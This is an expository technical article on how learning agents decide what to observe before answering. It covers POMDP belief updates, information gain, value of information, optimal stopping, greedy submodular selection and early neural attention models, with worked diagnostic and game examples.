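# How learning agents decide what to observe before they answer

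## What does it mean for an agent to seek information before it answers?

In artificial intelligence, information seeking means obtaining missing facts before answering or making a decision. For example, a medical system may order a blood test before it names a disease, or a travel assistant may ask about the budget before it proposes a route. The subject draws on decision theory, robotics and, since the mid-2010s, neural networks that learn from experience which observations to make.

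*Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019) describes a text game in which a player gathers information to answer a question. The game puts the player in a simulated house and asks, for instance, whether "ghargh" is edible. The word is made up, so the player can't rely on what it already knows. In the paper's sample run, the player starts in a backyard, where it tries to eat a ghargh and fails because there is none there. It goes south into a kitchen, sees a red ghargh on the counter, tries again to eat it and learns that it has to pick it up first. It picks the ghargh up and eats it, and the game responds "Not bad." The player then types "wait" to stop gathering information, and answers yes. A player that uses up its 80 moves must answer with whatever it has found.

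The player is an *agent*, a program that takes actions and receives observations in pursuit of some result. An *episode* is one complete run, from the question to the final answer. The *hidden state* is what the agent needs to know to answer but cannot see directly, which here is where the ghargh is and whether it is edible. A *query* is any action the agent takes to obtain an observation, such as walking into the kitchen or taking a bite. The *observation* is the result it receives, here a line or two of text. The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, given what it has observed so far. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action based on its history.

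In each round, the agent chooses a query, receives an observation, and revises its belief, then either queries again or stops and answers. Suppose it starts with even odds that ghargh is edible. Looking in the backyard shows only that the object is elsewhere, so the odds stay the same. Biting the object shows whether it is edible, so any further query is unnecessary.

Each choice in the loop depends on the replies to earlier ones, so a fixed list of queries is a poor substitute. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) uses the example of 20 Questions, where the best next question changes each turn because every reply rules out some candidates. In a plain-language account of the same work, Microsoft concluded that an agent must in some sense know what it knows and how that differs from what it needs to know.

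### The partially observable decision process

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It came from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) presented it to artificial intelligence researchers in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The model has six parts.

| Part | In words | In the text game |
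|---|---|---|
| States | Every way the world might be | The map, the place of each object, which objects are edible |
| Actions | Everything the agent can do | Commands such as "go south" or "eat", and the answer |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Eating the ghargh removes it from the house |
| Reward function | The expected immediate reward for each action in each state | For example, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one |
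| Observations | Everything the agent might perceive | Lines of text |
| Observation function | The probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to | Which description appears in which room |

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions. "Partially observable" means the agent receives observations but never the state itself.

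Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent in two. A *state estimator* combines the old belief, the last action and the new observation into a new belief, and the policy maps that belief to the next action. The estimator uses Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, then after action a and observation o the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

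where T is the transition function and O the observation function. The sum is the chance that the action brought the world to s′. O then weights that chance by how likely the observation would be in s′, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

An agent can learn where it is from not seeing its goal, as Kaelbling and colleagues illustrated with a corridor of four squares and a goal in the third. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it but cannot tell the other squares apart. It moves in the direction it intends nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise, and a wall at either end stops it. At the start, it assigns a probability of one third to each square other than the goal. It steps east and does not see the goal. If it had started in the second square, it would very probably be at the goal by now, so it is less likely to have started there. The probabilities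 become 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After another step east, again without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square rises to 0.74.

A correctly computed belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the agent has it, the history of past actions and observations provides no more information about the present state. Planning research still builds on this result, as in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026).

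The model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues thought this important because most actions do both. A robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Eating the ghargh answers the question but also uses up the ghargh. *Active feature acquisition*, which Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) cover in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, is a simpler family of problems in which gathering information does not change the hidden facts. Each query reveals one unknown value about the present case, such as a test result, at a stated cost. A special STOP action ends the inquiry and triggers the prediction.

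Language models that act as agents fit the same description. A web agent sees only the open tab or part of a page, so the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats its surroundings as a POMDP. Few such agents compute a belief, however. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the usual design as running the model repeatedly over a growing text log of actions and observations. The log contains everything needed to compute the belief, but nothing guarantees that the network computes it. The paper's claim that these agents lack a sufficient statistic of their history is therefore too strong if taken literally.

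A correct belief also does not guarantee a sensible action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) had a model choose a move in a grid world with a key and a door, then questioned it separately about the same scene. In some cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked although it had just chosen to go that way. The paper concedes that the separate question may have drawn out information that played no part in the original choice, but that would still illustrate how *belief tracking*, which takes in observations, and *query selection*, which chooses what to observe next, can fail independently.

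### How agents learn a policy

Kaelbling and colleagues assumed that the agent already has a correct model of its world. *Reinforcement learning* is for agents that lack one. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) defines it as optimising a reward while interacting with an environment whose workings the agent does not know. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total. Many systems use only an *outcome reward*, which depends on whether the final answer is right. It is hard to tell from a single reward after 80 moves which moves helped, and this problem is called *credit assignment*. Yuan and colleagues used a method that estimates the future reward of each possible command and favours the command with the highest estimate.

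A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, choosing each query at random according to the probabilities its network gives. For each query q, made after history h, the training algorithm adds up the reward R that followed and subtracts V(h), an estimate of the reward to be expected from that point. It then shifts the network's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(q | h) × (R − V(h))

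where π(q | h) is the probability the policy gave to that query. If things went better than expected, the query becomes more probable in similar situations, and if worse, less. The method needs no formula for how the world produces its replies. Bachman and colleagues added a second term, which improves the agent's predictions from whatever evidence its queries happened to bring in. The first term thus improves the choice of queries, and the second helps the agent make the most of the queries it has chosen, good or bad.

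*Supervised fine-tuning* needs no reward during training. A developer collects example outputs, such as transcripts of good questioning, and trains an existing model further so that it gives each successive word of the examples a higher probability. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, produced their examples by running a search with a small language model and keeping the questions that brought a puzzle nearer to its solution. They distinguish fine-tuning, which learns from data gathered beforehand, from reinforcement learning methods that generate data as they go. An agent fine-tuned to ask questions has therefore trained only on the histories in its examples, while reinforcement learning exposes an agent to the situations that its own queries create, including bad ones.

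### Attention, active learning and exploration

Three other subjects have similar vocabulary, and readers easily take one of them for information seeking.

*Attention*, in a neural network, is a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. A model answering a question about a page of text usually has the whole page, and attention helps it pass over the irrelevant sentences. Bachman and colleagues described information seeking as the opposite situation, in which the agent starts with incomplete knowledge and can add to it only through a restricted set of interactions. Attention alone cannot supply a fact that is missing from the input. Some image models are borderline cases. They move a small sensor across a picture and receive only what lies under it. The literature calls this attention, but each placement of the sensor is a query.

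*Active learning* in its classical sense concerns the training set. Because labels cost money, an algorithm picks the examples whose labels would most improve the finished classifier, and an expert labels those. In a hospital, active learning would choose which old scans a radiologist should annotate, whereas an information-seeking system would choose which test to run on today's patient. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) distinguishes the two by timing: active learning queries an oracle during training, and feature acquisition queries the environment afterwards, about the current case. Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Lopes and Montesano apply "active learning" to any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting for it. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023) notes that other researchers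 have used "active feature acquisition" for filling gaps in a training set.

*Exploration* usually means trying out actions during training to discover which ones lead to reward. In the basic version of Yuan and colleagues' training, the agent's commands were all random at first, and the random share fell to a tenth over 100,000 episodes. Those random commands were meant to help the agent learn. When the agent walks to the kitchen to look for the ghargh, it is gathering information to answer the current question. It still has to do this once fully trained, because the objects are in different places in the next game.

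The distinction between inquiry and training requires more care in *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. A *trial* consists of several episodes of the same unfamiliar task. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) reserves the first episode of each trial for gathering information and counts only the rewards from later episodes. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an initial period without counted rewards lets the agent take more risks. Even without such a period, an agent may give up reward in its early attempts to learn about the task, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this trade as part of the objective. Gathering information within a trial is inquiry rather than training, because the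 hidden state is the identity of the task, which stays the same throughout, so the whole trial acts as a single episode.

### Answers without inquiry

*Fixed-answer training* uses question and answer pairs in which each question always has the same answer, or in which the developer supplies all the needed facts at the start. Neither kind rewards a well-chosen query. If the answer never changes, the agent can rely on memory. Yuan and colleagues invented the word "ghargh" because an agent asked about apples, which are always edible, could answer without moving. If the facts come with the question, the agent only has to read and reason. Zhou and colleagues call this *passive reasoning* and observe that most tests of language models take this form. They contrast it with *active reasoning*, in which the model begins with part of the information and must obtain the rest.

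A system can therefore score well on answers without learning how to find them. Yuan and colleagues' agents, trained on a handful of games, reached 100% accuracy on questions like the one about ghargh while collecting almost none of the evidence. Those agents were small networks from 2019. Cui, Yuan and colleagues' *TALES* (2025), whose published runs now include models from 2026, reports that language models play synthetic text games well, but that even the best agents earn less than 25% of the available score within 100 steps on games written for people. For language models, training may be part of the problem. *InfoGatherer* (2026) argues that current methods reward a confident response to every question, even those too incomplete to answer.

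Recent language models often answer before they have the information they need. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff. In each task, a simulated human operator knew facts that were missing from the request and the records, for example that one driver had to be back by ten. The models could ask questions before submitting a plan, but their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the researchers put every missing fact into the opening message, the figure fell to between 5 and 28%, so weak planning can account for only a small part of the failures.

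## Which observation should an ideal agent choose, and when should it stop?

Decision theory answers both questions for an ideal agent, one that knows the probabilities governing its world, updates its belief correctly and has unlimited time to compute. The answers depend on what the agent wants the observations for. The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), considered experiments meant to gain knowledge, whether or not anyone has a decision to make. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), asked how much a decision maker should pay to find something out. Their two measures often agree, but they can rank the same observations in opposite orders.

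In a small medical example, a patient has illness X or illness Y with equal probability. Whichever illness it is, the strain is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The doctor scores 1 for naming the right illness and 0 for naming the wrong one, regardless of strain. One test identifies the strain without error. Another identifies the illness correctly 80% of the time, whichever illness the patient has.

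### Information in bits

Lindley borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For a belief b that gives probability b(s) to each hidden state s, the entropy is

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

and its unit is the bit. An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 split has 0.722 bits, and certainty has none. The doctor starts with four equally likely combinations of illness and strain, which makes 2 bits.

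*Expected information gain* is the average amount by which a query will lower this entropy. Nobody knows beforehand what the answer will be, so the calculation averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. An equivalent formula works with the entropy of the answer itself. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, use it to pick questions for an agent whose dialogues then serve to train a language model:

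EIG(q) = H[Pr(o | q)] − Σₛ b(s) H[Pr(o | s, q)]

Here q is the query and o is the answer. H[Pr(o | q)] is the entropy of the predicted answer, which measures how unsure the agent is of what it will hear. The sum after the minus sign is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the agent already knew the hidden state. It is subtracted because it comes from noise, which teaches the agent nothing about that state.

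The strain test is equally likely to report 1 or 2, so its result has an entropy of 1 bit. The strain determines the result exactly, so the test yields the full 1 bit of information. The illness test is also equally likely to come out either way, but it errs one time in five, so 0.722 bits of uncertainty about its result would remain even if the illness were known. Subtracting this noise from 1 bit leaves 0.278 bits of information. An agent that maximizes information will therefore order the strain test.

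When answers contain no noise, the subtracted sum is zero and the best query is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Among yes-or-no questions, this is the one whose probability of a yes is closest to one half. Suppose a player of 20 Questions has 16 equally likely candidates left. Asking whether the object is among a particular eight yields 1 bit. Asking whether it is one particular object yields 0.34 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be no. Four halving questions identify the object, and twenty can separate 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates. *Generalised binary search* is the rule of asking whichever available question splits the remaining probability most evenly.

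A player who may ask anything can fix the four questions in advance by numbering the 16 candidates in binary and asking for each digit. When only certain questions are available, choosing each one based on earlier replies can greatly reduce the number needed. In an example from Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), a hidden threshold lies along a row of n items, and each query reveals whether one item is above or below it. Any list of queries fixed in advance takes at least n/8 queries on average to locate the threshold, while binary search takes about log₂ n. For 1,000 items, that is at least 125 queries compared with about 10.

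The expected gain in bits is only as accurate as the agent's model of the answers. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a simulated user compares pairs of films and always gives the same reply to the same pair, but the agent asking the questions models the replies as slightly random. The expected gain from a pair therefore stays positive even after the agent has asked about it, and the agent can waste a turn by asking again.

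### What an observation is worth

Howard's example was a company bidding for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Without knowing its rivals' bids, the company chooses the bid with the highest expected profit. If a clairvoyant revealed the lowest rival bid, the company could bid just under it whenever that price would cover the expected cost of the work, and otherwise stay out. The company should pay the clairvoyant at most the difference between its expected profit with this information and its expected profit without it.

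The same subtraction gives the *value of information* of any query. If U(d | b) is the expected score of decision d under belief b, and bₒ is the belief after answer o, then

VOI(q) = Σₒ Pr(o | q) max_d U(d | bₒ) − max_d U(d | b)

Before any test, the doctor can only guess and has an expected score of 0.5. The strain test provides more than three times as many bits as the illness test, but it doesn't change the odds between X and Y, so the expected score stays at 0.5 and the test's value is 0. After the illness test, the doctor names the illness it indicates and is right 80% of the time, so the expected score rises to 0.8 and the test's value is 0.3.

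For an ideal agent this value is never negative, since the agent can always ignore the answer and decide as it would have without it. I. J. Good published a concise version of this argument in 1967. A query may still not be worth making, because the penalty for making it is subtracted afterwards. A query that yields zero bits about the hidden state leaves the belief unchanged, so its value must also be zero, although a query can yield some bits and still have zero value.

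One fix is to count only the bits that bear on the decision. The strain test then yields nothing, because it reveals nothing about the illness, while the illness test still yields 0.278 bits. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, show what can happen without this fix, using the example of a shop that may display any selection of its products to a customer, who picks a favourite from those on display. The best policy is to display everything. An algorithm that is also rewarded for learning the customer's full ranking displays everything once, learns which product the customer likes best, and then removes that product to find out which comes second. If the shop has enough products, the algorithm continues down the ranking in this way for some time.

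*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts agents that pursue reward with communication engineering, where the goal is to move bits. For these agents, bits are only a means to reward, so they have to weigh the money or time needed to get particular bits against the good those bits will do. Counting relevant bits isn't enough to make this comparison, because there is no set way to convert bits into money or time. The value of information is in the same units as the score, so the doctor can compare 0.3 directly with the price of a test.

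### When to stop

Calculating value one query at a time also has a defect, which appears when the doctor considers repeating the illness test. Suppose the first result points to X, so that the belief in X is 0.8, and the test errs independently each time. If the second result also points to X, the belief rises to 0.94. If it points to Y, the two results cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. Neither result gives the doctor a reason to switch to Y, so average accuracy stays at 0.80 and the second test has a value of zero, even though it provides about 0.18 bits of information about which illness the patient has. A doctor who orders only tests whose immediate value exceeds their cost will therefore stop after the first.

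Looking one test further ahead changes the verdict. The first two results disagree 32% of the time, and a third test then raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8. When they agree, the doctor stops with an accuracy of 0.94. Overall accuracy is

0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.896

which is 0.096 better than stopping after one test. The plan always uses a second test and uses a third 32% of the time, so it takes 1.32 further tests on average. It pays if a test costs less than 0.096 ÷ 1.32, or about 0.073 on the doctor's scale, where a correct diagnosis is worth 1. If the doctor had to order both further tests together, the same gain would take two tests every time and the limit would fall to 0.048.

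The doctor also shouldn't always stop at three tests. If the first two results disagree, the tally after the third is two to one and the belief is 0.8, as it was after the first test, so another test is worth its price if it was then. At prices a little below 0.073, the best rule is therefore to continue until one illness leads by two results, however long that takes. The same reasoning gives the best policy at other prices.

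| Price of a test | Best policy | Accuracy | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | Guess at once | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.073 to 0.3 | Take one test | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.023 to 0.073 | Test until one illness leads by two results | 0.94 | 2.9 |
| Below 0.023 | Require a lead of three or more | 0.98 or higher | 4.8 or more |

Mathematicians call this kind of problem *optimal stopping*. The general solution assigns each belief b a value V(b), the expected final score, minus all future costs, of an agent that behaves optimally from then on:

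V(b) = max { S(b), max_q [ −c(q) + Σₒ Pr(o | q) V(bₒ) ] }

S(b) is the expected score from answering now, and c(q) is the price of query q. The agent stops when S(b) is at least as large as the value of the best query. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of a second test includes the option of a third. Money already spent is not in the equation, so a doctor who has paid for five tests faces the same choice as one who reached the same belief after one. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities has to learn from experience when to stop.

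The doctor's calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Golovin and Krause note that noise is often *persistent*, meaning that the same query always returns the same answer, right or wrong. If a chemical in the patient's blood causes a wrong result today, it will cause the same wrong result tomorrow. Repeating the test then gives no information, so it has no value however far ahead the doctor plans.

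### Why exact planning is out of reach

The doctor's problem is easy because all that matters is how far one illness is ahead, so there are few beliefs to consider. Most problems can't be simplified this way. With ten tests, two possible results for each and five rounds of testing, there are 20⁵ or 3.2 million possible histories, and with ten rounds there are about ten trillion. A policy has to specify what to do after every history it can lead to. Beliefs also get larger, since twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about a patient make about a million possible hidden states.

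Golovin and Krause describe the search for optimal policies under partial observation as notoriously intractable, and Russo and Van Roy note that even storing such a policy is generally infeasible. Finding a policy that is nearly as good is also intractable in general. Golovin and Krause considered an agent that may make a limited number of queries, chosen from n possible ones. They proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reward within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best policy's, for any ε above zero. When n is large, an efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee at most a tiny fraction of the best policy's reward.

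Their proof uses treasure hunts, in which a group of clues jointly encodes the treasure's location. In a medical version, a patient's illness is X exactly when two blood markers match, and each marker is equally likely to be high or low. Testing one marker leaves the odds even, so that test has zero value and gives no information about the illness, although testing both settles the diagnosis. An agent that judges queries one at a time has no reason to test either marker, and if the two useful markers are hidden among thousands of useless ones, it has no quick way to find the pair.

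### When a greedy choice is good enough

Most practical systems are *greedy*. They score each possible query by its immediate benefit, make the highest-scoring one, update the belief and repeat. When some queries use more resources than others, they divide each query's benefit by the resources it uses. Li and colleagues state that their rule is greedy and that it neither looks ahead nor considers the final score. Golovin and Krause identified a condition under which greedy selection does limited harm.

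The condition concerns some measure of progress, such as the total probability of the hypotheses that the agent has ruled out. Let Δ(q | h) be the expected further progress from making query q after history h. Progress is *adaptive submodular* if

Δ(q | h) ≥ Δ(q | h′)

whenever h′ is a continuation of h. In words, a query never becomes more useful because the agent has already made others. This rules out treasure hunts, where one clue is useless until the agent has found its partner. Ruling out hypotheses with noiseless answers satisfies the condition, because the more hypotheses an agent has eliminated, the fewer are left for any given question to remove.

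If the agent has a fixed number of queries and progress also never goes backwards on average, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected progress of the best possible policy. Golovin and Krause also found that the agent doesn't have to rescore every query at each step. A query's old score is an upper limit on its current score, so the agent can skip any query whose old score is below the best current score. In a test with 357 traffic sensors on a California highway, this cut the number of calculations by a factor of 30 or more.

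For reaching a set goal at the lowest cost, Golovin and Krause first claimed that the greedy policy costs at most 1 + ln Q times the optimum, where Q is the amount of progress needed, measured in whole steps. Two other researchers found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and a corrected version gave the square of that figure. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, then proved a bound of 4(1 + ln Q) by a different method. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, showed that the original and squared bounds are both false.

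In the counterexample, an agent wants to find any sign of life in four hidden cells, each of which is live with a probability of 0.28. Query a reveals whether there is life in cells 1 and 2, query b covers cells 3 and 4, and query c covers cells 1 and 3. Query d costs more but always succeeds. The best policy is a, then b, then d. Queries a, b and c each cover two cells at the same cost, so they look equally good at the outset, and lowering the cost of c slightly is enough to make a greedy agent start there. Because c overlaps with both a and b, the agent makes all three queries before it turns to d. Its average cost is 15% above the optimum, although both disproved bounds imply that greedy choice is optimal in this example, because Q is 1. A computer search found a more complicated case in which the greedy agent's average cost is 30% above the optimum.

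The remaining bound is loose. For 1,000 equally likely diagnoses and noiseless tests, it allows the greedy policy to require about 32 times as much testing as the optimal policy. Al-Thani and colleagues report that the greedy policy performed very well on real problems of identifying a hypothesis, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical performance. The bound is also close to the best possible guarantee for an efficient method, since beating ln Q would require P = NP.

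These guarantees don't cover the doctor, however, because another illness test can become more useful as the doctor observes more, which adaptive submodularity doesn't allow. The test has a value of 0 after one result, but 0.3 after two results that disagree. Its expected gain in bits also rises, from 0.18 to 0.278. Both increases happen because the tests are noisy, so a result can cancel an earlier one and leave the doctor as uncertain as at the start. If the tests had no noise, a hypothesis that had been eliminated could never become possible again.

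*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) reports that greedy information gain, greedy value of information and generalised binary search can all perform poorly when answers are noisy. It proposes a substitute measure of progress called EC², which links every two hypotheses that call for different answers and chooses the test expected to cut the greatest total weight of links. This measure is adaptive submodular, although the doctor's real objective is not. However, *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) reports that if enough noise remains after every possible test, no policy can cut all the links.

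*Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) notes that greedy information gain remains the preferred method in experimental design, automated diagnosis and many other fields. It derives a guarantee for the greedy policy that depends on how well the noisy results separate the hypotheses, and gives examples where the separation is too small and the policy fails to pick informative tests. Greedy choice is therefore safest where answers are reliable and each is useful on its own, and riskier where the agent must combine several weak or interdependent clues.

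### Information-directed sampling

So far each query has had a fixed cost, but in many problems the cost is a missed opportunity. A shop that displays an unfamiliar product gives up the sale of a familiar one, and it learns something about its customers from every sale or failure. Problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards are called *bandit* problems, after the slot machine. The agent's *regret* is the reward it loses by not always taking the best action.

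Russo and Van Roy's *information-directed sampling* weighs this loss against relevant bits. In each round, the agent chooses the probabilities π with which it will take each action so as to minimise

Δ(π)² ÷ g(π)

Δ(π) is the expected regret in the coming round, and g(π) is the expected information gain about which action is best. The ratio is the squared expected regret per bit of expected information gain. An action with high expected regret in the coming round can still be the best choice if it reveals enough. The only reason to choose an action that reveals nothing relevant is its immediate reward.

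In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, exactly one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra option never gives more than one half, but the size of its reward identifies the winning option. *Thompson sampling*, a popular method, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. The extra option cannot be the best, so Thompson sampling never chooses it and tries the others one by one, which takes about 50 attempts on average when K is 100. Information-directed sampling chooses the extra option once and the winning option from then on.

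Information-directed sampling also avoids the problem that made the doctor stop after one test. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1 half the time, and an unfamiliar one gives the same reward either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If the agent thinks the better case has a probability of less than a quarter, a single success with the unfamiliar action can't change its preference. The *knowledge gradient*, a rule based on the value of one more observation, therefore assigns that observation no value. It chooses the familiar action, learns nothing from it, and so keeps choosing it forever. Information-directed sampling counts the information from a single trial even when it can't yet change the decision, and always has some probability of choosing the unfamiliar action. Russo and Van Roy proved that the method's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In simulations,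 it outperformed Thompson sampling even on the standard problems where Thompson sampling is known to work well.

It is still a one-step rule, used in place of a plan the agent can't compute. Russo and Van Roy designed it for long series of decisions, without a preference for early rewards, and the ratio can be hard to calculate when there are many actions. The rule would also miss the two blood markers that have to match, because neither reading alone gives any information about the right answer.

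## How did neural networks first learn where to look and what to ask?

Neural networks first learned to choose their own observations by moving a small window over a still image that they could not see whole. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts at this back to 1991 and credits the first systematic version in deep learning to *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014). The program in that 2014 paper, RAM, learned where to point its window from a reward for classifying the image correctly.

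### A window that moves

In RAM, each query is a pair of coordinates, and the reply is a *glimpse*, a few square patches of the image centred on that point. The smallest patch is sharp. Each larger patch covers twice the width of the one before with the same number of pixels, so detail fades away from the centre, as it does in human sight. A recurrent network combines each new glimpse and its location with an internal state carried over from earlier glimpses. One output sets the next location, and another classifies the object after the last glimpse. The internal state serves as a belief, although its numbers are not constrained to behave like probabilities.

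Mnih and colleagues knew the correct label of every training image, so they trained the classifier and the recurrent network with ordinary supervised learning. They did not know the best sequence of locations, so they used policy gradient to train the part that chose them, with a reward of 1 for a correct classification and 0 otherwise. The network proposed a point, and the program picked a random location near it.

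The first test used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and a window of 8 by 8, too small to hold a whole digit. With a single random glimpse, the classifier had an error rate of 42.85%. The rate fell to 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six, about the same as the 1.35% of a network that processed the entire digit. A harder test placed the digit on a canvas of 100 by 100 pixels among eight fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, RAM had an error rate of 10.83%, compared with 16.51% for a convolutional network of similar size that processed every pixel. Mnih and colleagues suggested that RAM copes better with clutter because it can direct its glimpses away from it.

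They did not test several glimpses at random locations, so their results don't show how much the choice of location contributed. Hassler and colleagues compared learned and random locations on their own cluttered images, each with one digit and five letters. After four glimpses, their system classified the digit correctly 99.4% of the time with learned locations and 90.6% with random ones. A network given the full image reached 99.5%.

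RAM also learned a simple video game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a ball falling down the screen. The window showed the ball's exact position only when the ball was close by. The best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time. Although it was rewarded only for catches, it learned to follow the ball with its window near the bottom of the screen.

*DRAW* (Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues, 2015) trains the window without reinforcement. Its window is a 12 by 12 grid of filters, each of which computes a weighted average of the pixels around its centre. Moving the grid slightly changes every average slightly, so calculus gives the direction to move it to reduce the classification error. On the cluttered canvas, this cut the error to 3.36% with eight glimpses. The paper lists 8.11% for RAM, which is lower than the figure in the 2014 preprint. The method works only when a formula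 describes how the reply changes with the query, as is the case for a picture but not for a person answering questions.

Both studies used training labels for one object per image. *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (2014) extended RAM's approach to house numbers in Google Street View, where the program had to find and read several digits in turn. The program learned to do both from labels that gave the digits but not their positions.

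### An objective for gathering information

Bachman and colleagues put tighter limits on what a query could reveal. One of RAM's glimpses on the cluttered canvas delivers 576 numbers, whereas their agent received a block of 4 by 4 pixels, or in one task the positions of a single letter. They also rewarded the agent after every reply instead of only at the end. In their notation, x is the part of the world the agent may query, y is a fact it has to predict and cannot query, and f is its prediction after the replies so far. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

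E [ Σₜ Rₜ( f(q₁, a₁, …, qₜ, aₜ), x, y ) ]

where qₜ and aₜ are the query and the reply at turn t, and E is the average over examples and over the agent's random choices. If x is a portrait and y is whether the person wears a hat, Rₜ could be the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the right answer. Since the sum covers every turn, an agent that is right and confident after three queries collects more than one that needs fifteen. The objective therefore favours speed without putting a price on queries.

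The parameters affect this sum in two places. They determine which queries the agent makes, and they determine what it predicts from the replies. Let p(τ) be the probability of a whole sequence τ of queries and replies, and R(τ) the total reward that follows from it. The product rule of calculus, with the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, gives

∇ Σ p(τ) R(τ) = Σ p(τ) [ ∇log p(τ) × R(τ) + ∇R(τ) ]

The logarithm of p(τ) is a sum of one term for each query and one for each reply. The replies come from the world and do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero. A query also can't influence rewards that the agent received before making it, so these drop out as well. That leaves

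E [ Σₜ ∇log π(qₜ | hₜ) × (Gₜ − V(hₜ)) + ∇Rₜ ]

The first term is the policy gradient given earlier, where hₜ is the history before query t and Gₜ is the reward from that query onwards. The second term, ∇Rₜ, improves the agent's predictions. Subtracting the forecast V(hₜ) makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

Bachman and colleagues could calculate the second term by standard methods. The first was much harder to estimate, because the same query may lead to a high or a low reward depending on what happens later. They estimated it with *generalised advantage estimation*, which mixes estimates based on one, two, three or more actual rewards, each added to V's forecast of the remaining rewards.

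They then added an intrinsic reward for learning about the scene. Besides predicting y, the network reconstructs all of x from the parts it has seen. The reward for each query is Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁, where Lₜ is the logarithm of the probability that the reconstruction assigns to the true scene after t replies. If a reply raises this probability from one eighth to one half, the reward is 2 bits. If the agent's predictions are correct Bayesian beliefs, the average reward equals the expected information gain about the scene.

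The differences add up to the total improvement between the first prediction and the last, so an agent can't gain extra reward by making its prediction worse and then correcting it. Like the doctor's strain test, however, this reward credits every bit of information about the scene, whether or not it helps to predict y. Bachman and colleagues added this reward to the task's own reward instead of using it alone. Computing it also requires the complete scene, which a developer has during training but an agent in use does not.

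### Four tasks

The network for images receives the image with unrevealed pixels masked out, and a grid that marks which pixels have been revealed. It returns a reconstruction of the image, a prediction of y, a forecast of reward and a probability for each block it has not yet requested.

In the first task, the agent had to classify a digit that covered at most 7.3% of a cluttered canvas of 104 by 104 pixels. Its error rate was 4.5% after 41 queries, mostly because it sometimes failed to find the digit in time. Bachman and colleagues then gave it a copy of the whole canvas shrunk to 13 by 13 pixels. The agent then went almost directly to the digit, and its error rate was 2.5% after only 10 queries.

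| Model | Numbers read from the image | Error |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, 8 glimpses | 4,608 | 8.11% |
| Gregor and colleagues, 4 glimpses | 576 | 4.18% |
| Gregor and colleagues, 8 glimpses | 1,152 | 3.36% |
| Bachman and colleagues, 41 queries | 656 | 4.5% |
| The same with summary, 10 queries | 329 | 2.5% |
| The same with summary, 20 queries | 489 | 1.5% |

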